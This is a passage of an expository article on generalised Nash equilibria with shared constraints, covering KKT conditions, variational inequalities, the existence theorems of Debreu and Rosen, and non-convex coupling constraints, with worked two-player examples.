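# Generalised Nash equilibria with shared constraints: existence, constraint qualifications and the choice of equilibrium

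## What is a generalised Nash equilibrium, and what makes a constraint shared?

A generalised Nash equilibrium (GNE) is a stable outcome among decision-makers who affect each other's costs and options. Electric cars charging from one transformer are a standard example. Each extra kilowatt one car draws can raise the price for the others and leaves them less capacity. Economists, engineers and mathematicians have studied such situations since the 1950s under several names, including abstract economy, pseudo-game and game with coupled constraints.

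### From Nash equilibrium to generalised Nash equilibrium

In an ordinary game, each player i of N players chooses x_i, a number or a list of numbers, from a fixed set. Player i's cost J_i(x_i, x_-i) depends on this choice and on x_-i, the choices of all the other players. A joint choice x = (x_1, …, x_N) is a Nash equilibrium if no player can lower their own cost by changing only their own choice.

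The players in such a game affect one another through their costs and in no other way. The generalised problem drops that restriction. Player i now picks from a feasible response set C_i(x_-i), which depends on what the others have picked. A joint choice x is a GNE if x_i lies in C_i(x_-i) for every player i and

J_i(x_i, x_-i) ≤ J_i(y_i, x_-i) for every y_i in C_i(x_-i) and every i.

At a generalised Nash equilibrium, no player can lower their own cost by a change that is feasible given the others' choices. The owner of a half-charged car may want more current, but if the transformer is at its limit, they have no feasible way to get it, and the outcome can still be an equilibrium. If the sets C_i do not vary with x_-i, the definition reduces to Nash's.

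The idea comes from economics. Debreu's *A social equilibrium existence theorem* (1952) gave conditions under which an equilibrium exists in social systems where each agent's available options depend on what everyone else does. Arrow and Debreu used the idea, under the name "abstract economy", in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1954). They needed it because consumers can buy only what their income covers at current prices, and those prices, along with part of the income, depend on what other agents do.

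Their model has consumers, firms and one fictitious "market participant" who sets prices. Firm j picks a production plan y_j to maximise its profit p·y_j at prices p. Consumer i picks a bundle of goods x_i to maximise utility within the budget

p·x_i ≤ p·e_i + max(0, Σ_j a_ij p·y_j),

where e_i is the consumer's initial stock of goods and a_ij is their share in the profit of firm j. The market participant picks non-negative prices that sum to one so as to maximise p·z, where z is the excess of demand over supply for each good. In effect this participant raises the price of whatever is scarce. Arrow and Debreu showed that the equilibria of this abstract economy are exactly the competitive equilibria of the economy, which let them prove that competitive equilibria exist. The "max(0, …)" in the budget is a safeguard. Without it, some combinations of prices and plans would saddle a consumer with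 such losses that they could afford no bundle at all, and their feasible set would be empty. At an equilibrium the safeguard changes nothing, because a firm can always shut down and make a profit of zero.

For about forty years, mainly economists studied the subject. Engineering applications began to appear in the 1990s, according to the survey *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Facchinei and Kanzow, 2007), and many of them involve a common resource such as a communication link or a transmission line. *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* (Hall, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) lists electricity markets, shared water basins and motion planning for autonomous vehicles as current applications, and works through the charging problem in detail. Each car owner weighs the penalty for falling short of a desired battery level against a price that rises with total demand, and the total charge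 may not exceed a fixed supply. In robotics, the shared constraint is often a safety rule, such as a requirement that no two robots collide.

### Individual and shared constraints

The budget in the Arrow–Debreu economy binds one consumer only. If consumer 1 overspends, consumer 2 has broken no rule. A transformer limit is different, because a total draw above capacity is infeasible for everyone at once. The formal version of this difference is short. A constraint is shared if there is a single region C of joint choices, written g(x) ≤ 0, and every player's feasible response set is a slice through it:

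C_i(x_-i) = {x_i : (x_i, x_-i) lies in C}.

Any joint choice is then feasible for all players or for none.

Individual constraints can leave a game with no GNE. For example, two countries lie on a river. The upstream country, player 2, would like to emit 2 units, and its own limit is 2. The downstream country, player 1, would like to emit 1 unit, but it must keep the pollution on its own stretch, x1 + x2, at or below 1, and it cannot emit less than zero. Player 2 emits 2 units, so player 1 breaches its limit even if it emits nothing. Player 1's feasible set is therefore empty, and the game has no GNE.

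Now suppose that both countries accept the downstream limit as binding on them. Player 2 must also keep x1 + x2 ≤ 1, and every split of the one unit between the two countries becomes an equilibrium, since each wants to emit more and neither can. Braouezec and Kiani (2022), in *Economic foundations of generalized games with shared constraint*, prove a more general result. Let K be the set of joint choices that satisfy everybody's individual constraint. If each player must stay inside K, every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium, because each player has fewer deviations to choose from. New equilibria can also appear, even in games that had none before.

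Reulke, Touati and El-Azouzi (2026), in *Equilibrium and Infeasibility*, take another approach when feasible sets may be empty. They replace each individual constraint with a penalty for violating it, let the penalty grow without bound, and accept the limit of the resulting equilibria as a solution, even if it violates some player's constraint.

Shared constraints are classified mainly by the shape of C. Suppose two robots enter a narrow crossing independently, with probabilities x1 and x2, and a safety rule caps the probability that both enter at 1/4, so x1·x2 ≤ 1/4. If either robot's probability is fixed, the allowed values of the other's form an interval. The constraint is therefore playerwise convex, meaning that each player's feasible set is convex when the other's choice is fixed. But C itself is not convex, because (1, 1/4) and (1/4, 1) satisfy the rule while their midpoint, (5/8,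 5/8), gives a product of about 0.39 and violates it.

Jordan and Kamgarpour (2025) point out in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* that products like this one are common when players randomise. They also give a region in two separate pieces, where (x1 − 1/2)(x2 − 1/2) must lie between 1/111 and 1/11 and both choices must lie between 0 and 1. Given the other player's choice, each player's feasible set is still either an interval or empty. It is empty for player 2 when x1 = 1/2, for example, because the product is then zero whatever x2 is. So a player's feasible set can be empty even when the constraint is shared, although at any feasible joint choice each player can at least keep their current choice.

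The constraint x1 + x2 ≤ 1 is jointly convex because the region C of feasible joint choices is a convex set, meaning that the line segment between any two points in C stays in C. This is the best understood case and covers most capacity limits. However, Facchinei and Kanzow remark that in practice joint convexity is likely to hold only when the shared constraints are linear.

### A two-player example

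Facchinei and Kanzow illustrate the jointly convex case with a simple two-player game. Player 1 chooses x1 to minimise (x1 − 1)², player 2 chooses x2 to minimise (x2 − 1/2)², and both face the constraint x1 + x2 ≤ 1. Without the constraint, player 1 would choose 1 and player 2 would choose 1/2, for a total of 3/2, which exceeds the limit. Neither player's cost depends on the other's choice, so they interact only through the shared constraint.

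Given x2, player 1 takes 1 unit if that fits and otherwise whatever remains. Player 2 does likewise with half a unit. The best responses are

- player 1: x1 = 1 if x2 ≤ 0, and x1 = 1 − x2 if x2 ≥ 0;
- player 2: x2 = 1/2 if x1 ≤ 1/2, and x2 = 1 − x1 if x1 ≥ 1/2.

With x1 on the horizontal axis and x2 on the vertical, player 1's best response runs up the line x1 = 1 to (1, 0), then follows the capacity line x1 + x2 = 1 up and to the left. Player 2's best response runs right along the line x2 = 1/2 to (1/2, 1/2), then follows the capacity line down and to the right. The two curves coincide from (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 0), whereas in an ordinary game they would usually cross at isolated points.

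Every point (α, 1 − α) with α between 1/2 and 1 is therefore a GNE, and there are no others. If α were above 1, player 1 would hold more than they want and would cut back. If α were below 1/2, player 2 would do the same. The equilibria differ a good deal in who bears the shortage, since player 1 gets exactly what they want at (1, 0) and player 2 does at (1/2, 1/2).

### Multipliers, KKT conditions and variational inequalities

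Calculus gives a second description of the same equilibria. At a GNE each player solves a constrained minimisation problem with the others' choices fixed, so the usual first-order conditions of constrained optimisation apply to each player separately. For player i they are

∇_i J_i(x) + ∇_i g(x)ᵀ λ_i = 0, λ_i ≥ 0, g(x) ≤ 0, λ_i·g(x) = 0,

where ∇_i means the gradient with respect to x_i. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. The vector λ_i holds player i's Lagrange multipliers, one for each constraint. The first equation balances the player's wish to lower their cost against the pressure of the constraints, and the last one sets the multiplier of any slack constraint to zero. A GNE has such multipliers if the constraints satisfy a regularity condition known as a constraint qualification. In the other direction, if each player's problem is convex, any point that satisfies the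 KKT conditions for all players is a GNE.

A multiplier is also a shadow price, which is the rate at which the player's cost would fall if the constraint were loosened slightly. In the example the conditions are 2(x1 − 1) + λ_1 = 0 and 2(x2 − 1/2) + λ_2 = 0, so at the equilibrium (α, 1 − α) the multipliers are λ_1 = 2(1 − α) and λ_2 = 2α − 1. At (3/4, 1/4) both equal 1/2. If x2 stays at 1/4 and the capacity rises from 1 to 1.01, player 1 moves from 0.75 to 0.76 and their cost falls from 0.0625 to 0.0576. That fall of 0.0049 is close to λ_1 times the increase in capacity, 1/2 × 0.01 = 0.005.

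| Equilibrium | Cost of player 1 | Cost of player 2 | λ_1 | λ_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2) | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (3/4, 1/4) | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |

Each player thus has their own multiplier for the same constraint, and the two multipliers usually differ. A player who gets all they want puts no value on extra capacity, while the other player values it highly.

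It is often handy to treat the players' problems as one. Stack each player's gradient of their own cost into a single vector, the pseudo-gradient F(x) = (∇_1 J_1(x), …, ∇_N J_N(x)). In the example F(x) = (2x1 − 2, 2x2 − 1). The name warns that F need not be the gradient of any one function. With it one can pose a variational inequality: find x in C such that

F(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0 for every y in C.

If all players had the same cost function J, F would be the gradient of J and the inequality would mean that no feasible direction lowers J to first order. When the costs differ, the inequality sums the first-order changes in all the players' costs, each measured along that player's own part of the move.

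In the variational inequality, y may change every player's choice at once, whereas the GNE condition involves only changes by one player at a time. At (3/4, 1/4) the pseudo-gradient is (−1/2, −1/2), so F(x)·(y − x) = (1 − y1 − y2)/2, which is never negative on C, and the point solves the inequality. At (1/2, 1/2) the pseudo-gradient is (−1, 0), and y = (1, 0) gives −1/2, so this point is a GNE but not a solution. For jointly convex constraints and convex costs, every solution of the variational inequality is a GNE, called a variational equilibrium, but most GNEs are not solutions. To capture every GNE, y must range over the product of the sets C_i(x_-i) instead of over C. That product depends on x, so the problem becomes a quasi-variational inequality, which is much harder to solve.

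### Is it a game at all?

In a 1983 book quoted by Facchinei and Kanzow, the economic theorist Tatsuro Ichiishi objected that player j must know the others' choices to know which of j's own choices are feasible, and the others must likewise know j's. If everyone moves simultaneously, no player can tell which choices are feasible. Ichiishi concluded that an abstract economy is a "pseudo-game", useful "only as a mathematical tool to establish existence theorems".

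In the two-player example, suppose both players know all the equilibria and each aims for their favourite. Player 1 takes 1 unit and player 2 takes half a unit, so the total is 3/2, which violates the shared constraint. Even a well-meaning player has to guess which equilibrium the other is aiming for.

The difficulty disappears if the players move in turn and only the later one has to respect the limit. *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2021) makes this point and adds that the outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits first, and need not be a GNE. In the example, the outcome is a GNE whichever player leads. It is (1, 0) if player 1 leads and (1/2, 1/2) if player 2 leads, so the order of moves decides which player gets less than they want.

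*Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (2023) lists the usual ways to keep simultaneous moves feasible: agreements, self-restriction and outside enforcement. Braouezec and Kiani rely on agreements and outside enforcement. In their account, a binding agreement or a regulation turns separate limits into a shared one, and they assume that the players have settled it beforehand. A fine for infeasible outcomes, perhaps the simplest form of enforcement, changes the game. Goktas, Parkes and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Adversarial Equilibrium Solvers*, note that the Nash equilibria of the penalised game generally do not match the GNEs of the original and can be trivial. Suppose that two people each claim a share of a cake, and both get nothing if the claims exceed the whole. If both claim all of it, neither gains by claiming less, so this infeasible outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Penalties can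 also miss equilibria. Reulke and colleagues give a two-player game with individual constraints in which (0, 0) is a GNE that their growing penalties never reach.

A better approach is to price the shared constraints. Pang (2019), in *Four Lectures on Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems in Finite Dimensions*, adds a "market player" who sets a price on each one, much as Arrow and Debreu's market participant does for goods. The other players then minimise their cost plus the charge, over sets that no longer depend on anyone else's choice, which makes this an ordinary game. In the example, a charge of 1/2 per unit leads player 1 to take 3/4 and player 2 to take 1/4. The total is exactly 1, and neither player had to know what the other would do. With personal prices λ_1 = 2(1 − α) and λ_2 = 2α − 1, the same method supports any equilibrium on the segment. However, the problem of missing knowledge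 that Ichiishi identified now falls on whoever sets the prices, who must either know the players' costs or adjust the prices until the players' choices satisfy the constraint.

In many engineering applications, the players are only a modelling device. Facchinei and Kanzow describe broadband lines that run through one telephone cable and interfere with each other. Each line is modelled as a player that minimises its transmission power subject to achieving a minimum data rate, and the rate it achieves depends on the power in all the other lines. A single engineer regards the GNE as a good allocation, computes it and sets every line accordingly, so it doesn't matter what each player would know when it moves.

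## When is an equilibrium guaranteed to exist in a convex problem?

Two classical theorems give conditions under which a convex problem has a GNE. Debreu's 1952 theorem, which Arrow and Debreu then used for their model economy, lets each player have their own constraints. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proved existence for players who share one convex feasible region. Both proofs describe an equilibrium as a fixed point of a map. Rosen's then applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Debreu's uses a more general fixed-point theorem, but Kakutani's is enough for the simplified version given below.

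### Best responses as a fixed-point problem

Let B_i(x_-i) be the set of player i's best responses, meaning the choices in C_i(x_-i) that minimise player i's cost when the others choose x_-i. Let B(x) = B_1(x_-1) × … × B_N(x_-N). A joint choice x is a GNE exactly when x_i lies in B_i(x_-i) for every i, which means that x lies in B(x) and so is a fixed point of B.

B assigns a set to each x, because a player can have several equally good choices. Kakutani's 1941 theorem covers such maps. Let K be a non-empty, convex, compact (closed and bounded) set in Euclidean space, and let T assign to each x in K a non-empty, closed, convex subset T(x) of K. If T is upper semicontinuous, meaning here that its graph is closed, then some x lies in T(x). Kakutani originally stated the theorem for simplices, which generalise triangles to any dimension, and *The Nash Equilibrium Theorem in the Fixed Point Theory*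 gives the version for closed, bounded, convex sets as a corollary.

The theorem can be pictured in one dimension. Let K be the interval from 0 to 1 and draw the graph of T in the unit square, with T(x) above each x. The graph runs from the left edge to the right edge, and any vertical segments in it have no gaps because each T(x) is convex. Such a graph must meet the diagonal, and wherever it does, x lies in T(x). If T(x) could consist of two separate points, the graph could jump from one side of the diagonal to the other without meeting it.

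### Response sets that vary continuously

For B to satisfy Kakutani's conditions, the feasible response sets must change continuously as the other players change their choices. This continuity has two parts, both stated for any sequence of the others' choices x_-i^n that converges to x_-i.

- C_i is upper semicontinuous if nothing is lost in the limit. If y_i^n is feasible against x_-i^n for each n and the y_i^n converge to y_i, then y_i is feasible against x_-i.
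- C_i is lower semicontinuous if nothing appears from nowhere in the limit. For every y_i that is feasible against x_-i, there are choices y_i^n, feasible against x_-i^n, that converge to y_i.

(The first of these is the general definition specialised to sets that stay within one compact set.)

*Existence Theorems for Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Dutang, 2013) gives small examples of each failure. Let F(x) = [−1, 1] for x ≠ 0 and F(0) = {0}. The graph is a horizontal band with only the midpoint left at x = 0. Points in the band converge to the missing points at x = 0, so F is lower but not upper semicontinuous. Now let G(x) = {0} for x ≠ 0 and G(0) = [−1, 1]. The graph is a horizontal line with a vertical spike at x = 0. Points on the line cannot converge to the tip of the spike, so G is upper but not lower semicontinuous.

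The existence theorem, in the simplified form that Ichiishi gave in his 1983 book, can now be stated. Suppose each player i has a non-empty, compact, convex set K_i such that, whenever the others choose from their own sets K_j,

- C_i(x_-i) is a non-empty, closed, convex subset of K_i;
- C_i is both upper and lower semicontinuous;
- J_i is continuous, and quasi-convex in x_i.

Then the game has a GNE. A cost function is quasi-convex if, on the line between any two choices, the cost never exceeds the higher of the two end values. Every convex function is quasi-convex, and so are some non-convex functions, such as √|x|.

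Dutang writes out the proof in full, checking Kakutani's conditions for B on the box K = K_1 × … × K_N. Each set B_i(x_-i) is non-empty because a continuous cost attains its minimum on a non-empty compact set. The set is convex because, if y_i and z_i are both best responses, every point between them is feasible and, by quasi-convexity, has no higher cost.

That leaves the closed graph. Let x_-i^n converge to x_-i, let y_i^n be a best response to x_-i^n, and let the y_i^n converge to y_i. By upper semicontinuity y_i is feasible against x_-i. To see that it is a best response, take any other choice z_i that is feasible against x_-i. By lower semicontinuity there are choices z_i^n, feasible against x_-i^n, that converge to z_i. Since y_i^n is a best response,

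J_i(y_i^n, x_-i^n) ≤ J_i(z_i^n, x_-i^n),

and as n grows, continuity of the cost gives J_i(y_i, x_-i) ≤ J_i(z_i, x_-i). So y_i is a best response, and the graph of B_i is closed. (This step is part of a general result known as Berge's maximum theorem.) B therefore satisfies all of Kakutani's conditions and has a fixed point, which is a GNE.

### Why Slater's condition helps

Suppose player i's response set consists of the x_i with g_i(x_i, x_-i) ≤ 0, where g_i is continuous, and convex in x_i. The response set is then upper semicontinuous, because weak inequalities between continuous functions are preserved in the limit. Lower semicontinuity needs a further assumption, and Slater's condition is enough. It requires that, against x_-i, player i has some choice s_i that satisfies every constraint strictly, g_i(s_i, x_-i) < 0.

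Moving any feasible y_i a small fraction t of the way towards s_i gives the point (1 − t)y_i + t·s_i. By convexity, this point satisfies every constraint strictly, even if y_i is on the boundary. Strict inequalities still hold after small changes in x_-i, so the point remains feasible once x_-i^n is close enough to x_-i. Letting t shrink to zero slowly enough as n grows gives feasible choices that converge to y_i.

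Without such a point, the game may have no equilibrium. Suppose player 1 sets how far a valve is open and player 2 sets the speed of a pump, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The pump may run only if the valve is at least half open, so player 2 faces the constraint x2·(1/2 − x1) ≤ 0. Player 2 wants full speed and minimises (x2 − 1)², while player 1 wants the two settings to add up to 1 and minimises (x1 + x2 − 1)². If the valve is less than half open, the pump is off and player 1 wants to open the valve fully. If the valve is at least half open, the pump runs at full speed and player 1 wants to close the valve. No equilibrium exists, although the game meets every other condition of the theorem. Player 2's feasible set contains only 0 for x1 below 1/2 and jumps to the whole interval [0, 1] at x1 = 1/2, where the constraint becomes 0 ≤ 0 and no speed satisfies it strictly.

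Arrow and Debreu had to deal with the same kind of jump in the budget constraint. Suppose a consumer owns one unit of good 1 and nothing else, and the two goods cost p and 1 − p. When p is positive, the consumer can afford at most one unit of good 1. At p = 0, good 1 is free, so the consumer can have five units of it with no income.

Their remedy is to assume that the consumer can always afford some bundle with money to spare. Suppose the consumer has an income of 10 and wants a bundle that costs exactly 10, while a cheap bundle costs 4. If the price of the wanted bundle rises to 10.3 and the cheap one still costs 4, the consumer can afford a mixture of the two with a share of 6/6.3, or about 95%, of the wanted bundle. As the price change shrinks to zero, that share goes to 100%, so the budget set is lower semicontinuous. This is the Slater argument with an explicit formula for t.

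To guarantee a cheap bundle at all prices, Arrow and Debreu assume that each consumer could live on less than their initial stock of every good. They call this "clearly unrealistic" and prove a second theorem in which, roughly, each person only needs to be able to supply some kind of labour that is always useful in production. They also describe how the labour market could have no equilibrium wage if labour were not always useful. If the other inputs limit how many workers firms can employ, the supply of labour may exceed demand at every positive wage, while at a wage of zero firms want workers but nobody offers to work.

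Slater's condition is sufficient for lower semicontinuity but not necessary. In the game with costs (x1 − 1)² and (x2 − 1/2)² and the constraint x1 + x2 ≤ 1, requiring both choices to lie between 0 and 1 doesn't change the equilibria. With this requirement, player 1's only feasible choice when x2 = 1 is 0, so no choice satisfies the constraints strictly. But the response set [0, 1 − x2] shrinks continuously to that point as x2 rises to 1, so it is still lower semicontinuous.

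### Rosen's proof for one convex region

In that two-player game, the best responses to (0, 0) are 1 and 1/2, and their sum of 3/2 exceeds the limit. The map B can thus send a feasible joint choice to an infeasible one. Debreu's theorem therefore works on the whole box K and requires every player to have a feasible response even to combinations that could never occur at an equilibrium.

For a shared constraint, Rosen's construction never leaves the feasible region. Suppose C is non-empty, compact and convex, and each J_i is continuous, and convex in x_i. Fix positive weights r_1, …, r_N (all equal to 1 if there is no reason to choose others). For joint choices x and y in C, define

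ρ(x, y) = Σ_i r_i J_i(y_i, x_-i),

and let Γ(x) be the set of all y in C that minimise ρ(x, y). Here all players move together to y, subject to the shared constraint, but the cost of each is computed as if the others had stayed at x. So ρ(x, y) is in general not the players' total cost at y, and a fixed point of Γ need not minimise their total cost.

Γ meets Kakutani's conditions on C. The set Γ(x) is non-empty because C is compact, and convex because ρ is convex in y and C is convex. The graph of Γ is closed by the limit argument used above, which is simpler here because y always ranges over C and there is no response set whose continuity must be checked. By Kakutani's theorem, some x* in C lies in Γ(x*).

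It remains to show that x* is a GNE. Pick a player i and any choice z_i that is feasible for them, so that the joint choice y = (z_i, x*_-i) lies in C. Since x* minimises ρ(x*, ·) over C,

ρ(x*, x*) ≤ ρ(x*, y).

Every other player j has y_j = x*_j, so the two sums differ only in player i's term, and the inequality reduces to r_i J_i(x*_i, x*_-i) ≤ r_i J_i(z_i, x*_-i). Dividing by r_i shows that player i gains nothing by switching to z_i. The same holds for every player, so x* is a GNE.

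This argument uses no derivatives, Lagrange multipliers or constraint qualification. *On Local Uniqueness of Normalized Nash Equilibria* (Shikhman, 2022) presents Rosen's proof with a different last step, which uses Slater's condition on C to obtain the KKT conditions. This step proves the stronger result that the equilibrium is normalised, with the weights determining the proportions of the multipliers. To prove existence alone, it is enough to vary one player's part of y.

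In the two-player example, neither cost depends on the other player's choice, so ρ(x, y) = r_1(y1 − 1)² + r_2(y2 − 1/2)² does not depend on x. Γ(x) is therefore the same single point for every x, and that point is an equilibrium. With equal weights it is (3/4, 1/4). With r_2 twice as large as r_1 it is (2/3, 1/3), which is closer to player 2's preferred value of 1/2. Each choice of weights produces an equilibrium, so the theorem proves that one exists but does not determine which one the players reach.

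### How the assumptions compare

| | Debreu, Arrow and Debreu (Ichiishi's form) | Rosen |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | may differ between players | one region C for all players |
| Response sets | non-empty and convex against every combination in the box | may be empty outside C |
| How response sets vary | upper and lower semicontinuous | no condition |
| Costs in the player's own choice | quasi-convex | convex |
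| Map with the fixed point | product of best responses | minimisers of ρ(x, ·) over C |

Non-empty response sets are harder to guarantee than they may seem. Dutang calls this "the most challenging assumption" and finds no general test for it beyond a strict inequality. Suppose three cars share one unit of charging capacity, and none can draw less than zero. Each could draw the whole unit if the others drew nothing, so the box of possible draws must include the case where cars 2 and 3 both draw 1, which leaves car 1 with no feasible choice. Debreu's theorem therefore does not apply, but Rosen's does, because the region x1 + x2 + x3 ≤ 1 with non-negative draws is compact and convex.

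The safeguard in Arrow and Debreu's budget constraint would also work here. If car 1 may draw up to max(0, 1 − x2 − x3), and likewise for the others, no response set is empty. Every equilibrium of the amended game also respects the capacity, because any car that draws a positive amount can draw no more than the capacity the others leave. However, a modeller has to find such a repair case by case.

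Even when C is convex, a player's feasible set can change discontinuously with the other players' choices. One example is the convex hull of a disc and a point at height 1 directly above a point p on the disc's rim. One player chooses a point in the disc, and the other chooses a height within the solid above that point. At p the second player may choose any height from 0 to 1, but at every other point of the rim only height 0 is available. The second player's feasible set is therefore not lower semicontinuous at p. Because the solid is compact and convex, Rosen's theorem still gives an equilibrium for any costs that are continuous, and convex in each player's own choice.

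On the other hand, Rosen's argument can break down if the costs are only quasi-convex, because a sum of quasi-convex functions need not be quasi-convex. Suppose the two players' costs are √y1 and √y2, each between 0 and 1, and they must jointly supply at least one unit, y1 + y2 ≥ 1. With equal weights the total is lowest at (1, 0) and (0, 1), where it is 1. At the midpoint it is about 1.41. Γ(x) then consists of two separate points, and Kakutani's theorem no longer applies to it. (The game does have equilibria, among them these two points.)

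Rosen's theorem does not cover constraints that bind only one player, such as the budgets in the Arrow–Debreu economy. It also does not cover a non-convex shared region, where proving existence requires a different kind of fixed-point theorem.

### Games without an equilibrium

Compactness matters even when there are no constraints at all. Facchinei and Kanzow give a two-player game in which each player may choose any real number and the costs are

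J_1 = x1²/2 − x1·x2 and J_2 = x2²/2 − (x1 + 1)·x2.

Player 1 wants to match player 2, who wants to be one ahead, so their best responses are x1 = x2 and x2 = x1 + 1. These are distinct parallel lines, so there is no equilibrium, although each player's cost is strongly convex in their own choice. If the players respond in turn, their choices increase without bound.

If both players must choose from the interval [0, M], the game satisfies the hypotheses of both theorems and has exactly one equilibrium, (M, M). This equilibrium lies at the bound and moves with it as M increases. Anyone who adds a large bound to make a theorem apply therefore has to check that the equilibrium does not depend on the bound. A shared limit can also restore existence. With x1 + x2 ≤ 10, every point on the line x1 + x2 = 10 with x1 between 4.5 and 5 is a GNE, even though the region is still unbounded below.

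Arrow and Debreu's economy is unbounded too, since nothing in the description of a single firm limits its output. They first show that the economy's resources bound every consumption and production plan that can be part of a feasible allocation. They then confine consumers and firms to a cube that has all these plans in its interior, and obtain an equilibrium there. This remains an equilibrium when the cube is removed. If a consumer preferred an affordable bundle outside the cube, mixing a little of it into the equilibrium bundle would give a better affordable bundle inside the cube, which contradicts the equilibrium.

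In the second non-existence example, from Jordan and Kamgarpour, the players' choices are bounded but their constraints are not shared. Each player chooses a number between 0 and 1 and wants their own number to be as small as possible. Player 1's constraint is x2 ≥ 1/2 and player 2's is x1 ≥ 1/2, so each constraint depends only on the other player's choice. At any feasible joint choice, both numbers are at least 1/2, so player 1 can gain by dropping to 0. This breaks player 2's constraint but not player 1's own. There is therefore no GNE, even though every cost and constraint is linear.

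The non-emptiness assumption fails because player 1's response set is the whole interval [0, 1] if x2 ≥ 1/2 and empty otherwise. If both players had to respect both constraints, C would be the square [1/2, 1] × [1/2, 1], Rosen's theorem would apply, and (1/2, 1/2) would be the only equilibrium.

Without quasi-convexity, an equilibrium may also fail to exist. Suppose two players choose points between −1 and 1. Player 1 minimises J_1 = −(x1 − x2)², so wants to be as far as possible from player 2, while player 2 minimises J_2 = (x1 − x2)², so wants to be as close as possible to player 1. Player 2 always moves to player 1's position, and player 1 then moves away to one of the ends, so the game has no equilibrium. When player 2 is at 0, player 1's best responses are the two ends and no point between them, so the best-response set is not convex.

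The pursuit game also exposes a gap in a published theorem. Dutang derives existence from the quasi-variational inequality without assuming any convexity of the costs, and the game satisfies the theorem's conditions. At (0, 0) both players' gradients are zero, so the point solves the inequality, but player 1's cost is as high as it can be. If the costs are convex, a solution of the inequality is a GNE, so the theorem is correct.

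### Weaker assumptions

Later work has relaxed the assumptions of compactness, quasi-convexity and continuous costs. Continuity fails in some standard economic models, such as Bertrand's model of price competition. There, the cheaper of two firms supplies the whole market, so a firm's profit drops abruptly when the other undercuts it by a penny. Facchinei and Kanzow report that most research on games with discontinuous costs, including an influential 1986 paper by Dasgupta and Maskin, covers only ordinary Nash games.

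The most general result they found for generalised games keeps the assumptions of Ichiishi's version but requires the costs only to be pseudocontinuous. A pseudocontinuous function may jump, but not over or onto a value that it takes elsewhere. The function equal to z for z ≤ 0 and z + 1 for z > 0 is pseudocontinuous because it takes no value in (0, 1]. Bertrand's profits are not, because they jump across amounts that a firm can earn at other prices.

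Some existence results replace compactness with a condition on the total that players could save by deviating one at a time. For a joint choice x, this total is the sum over all players of the difference between the current cost and the cost of a best response. It is never negative at a feasible point and is zero exactly at a GNE. The results that Facchinei and Kanzow cite assume, very roughly, that the joint choices at which little can be saved form a bounded set. In their unbounded game the total is (d² + (d − 1)²)/2, where d = x2 − x1. It never falls below 1/4, and the joint choices at which it is small form an infinite strip. Facchinei and Kanzow warn that mistakes are easy to make here, and mention a published corollary that generalised too far.

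There are fewer results without quasi-convexity, although economists have good reason to want them. In models where firms have market power, the assumption has no economic basis and serves only to make the proof work. Debreu's original theorem is somewhat more general than Ichiishi's version in this respect, since it requires each set of best responses to be contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point within itself. Every non-empty convex set is contractible, and so is every star-shaped set. The set made up of the two ends of the interval in the pursuit game is not, so even Debreu's theorem does not cover that game.

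## Does an equilibrium exist when the shared region is not convex?

An equilibrium often exists, but the general theorems require strong conditions. In the example of the two robots at the crossing, suppose we lower the cap on x1·x2, the probability that both enter, from 1/4 to 0.15. The region is still not convex, so Rosen's theorem does not apply. Debreu's theorem does, because either robot can always choose zero and robot 1's response set, [0, min(1, 0.15/x2)], varies continuously with x2.

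Debreu's theorem also does not apply if we add a rule that the expected number of robots that enter must be at least 0.8, so x1 + x2 ≥ 0.8. If x2 = 0.4, robot 1 has no feasible choice, because the safety rule requires x1 ≤ 0.375 and the new rule requires x1 ≥ 0.4. The same happens for every x2 strictly between 0.3 and 0.5. The region therefore splits into two pieces, one in which robot 1 enters often and one in which robot 2 does.

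### Convexity for one player at a time

Jordan and Kamgarpour prove an existence theorem that asks for convexity only in each player's own choice. In terms of costs, each player i chooses from a fixed, compact, convex set X_i, and C consists of the joint choices that also satisfy finitely many shared constraints g_j(x) ≤ 0. They assume that

- C is non-empty, and all costs and constraint functions are continuous;
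- J_i and every g_j are convex in x_i when x_-i is fixed;
- at every x in C, each player i has a direction d_i with ∇_i g_j(x)·d_i < 0 for every binding constraint j.

The theorem then gives a GNE. The third assumption is a version of the Mangasarian–Fromovitz condition (MFCQ). The usual condition lets all players move together to get strictly inside the binding constraints, but this version requires that each player can do so alone. The rule x1·x2 ≤ 0.15 meets this requirement because both probabilities are positive when it binds, so either robot can get strictly inside by lowering its own.

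The theorem is correct for two players who each choose one number. It is false in the general form that Jordan and Kamgarpour state, as a counterexample below shows.

### The proof for two players

Let D be any connected component of C. If one player's choice is fixed, the other's feasible choices form an interval. An interval is connected, so it lies in a single component, and neither player can leave D by a feasible change of their own choice.

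These intervals vary continuously as long as they remain non-empty. Continuity could fail only if a whole interval of choices were feasible at one value of x1 and most of it became infeasible at nearby values. By the third assumption, player 2 can move a little from any choice in the interior of such an interval and satisfy every constraint strictly, so the Slater argument from the convex case rules this out. If the interval is a single point, no such loss can occur.

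Next, we show that D is contractible by shrinking it continuously to a point without leaving it. Let m(x1) be the midpoint of player 2's interval given x1. We first slide each point (x1, x2) of D vertically to (x1, m(x1)), which keeps it inside the interval. The points then all lie on the curve x2 = m(x1). Because D is connected, the values of x1 that occur in D form an interval, so we can slide every point along the curve until x1 reaches the midpoint of that interval. With the rule x1·x2 ≤ 0.15, the point (0.2, 0.7) first drops to (0.2, 0.375) and then slides along the curve to (0.5, 0.15), where every other point also ends.

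Jordan and Kamgarpour then apply best responses one player at a time. In the game with costs (x1 − 1)² and (x2 − 1/2)², player 1 wants 1 and player 2 wants 1/2. Suppose both start at 0. If they respond simultaneously, they land on (1, 1/2), which is outside D. If player 1 moves first, they reach (1, 0), and player 2 then responds to x1 = 1 by moving to 0.15. Each move is feasible given the other player's current choice, so the joint choice never leaves D.

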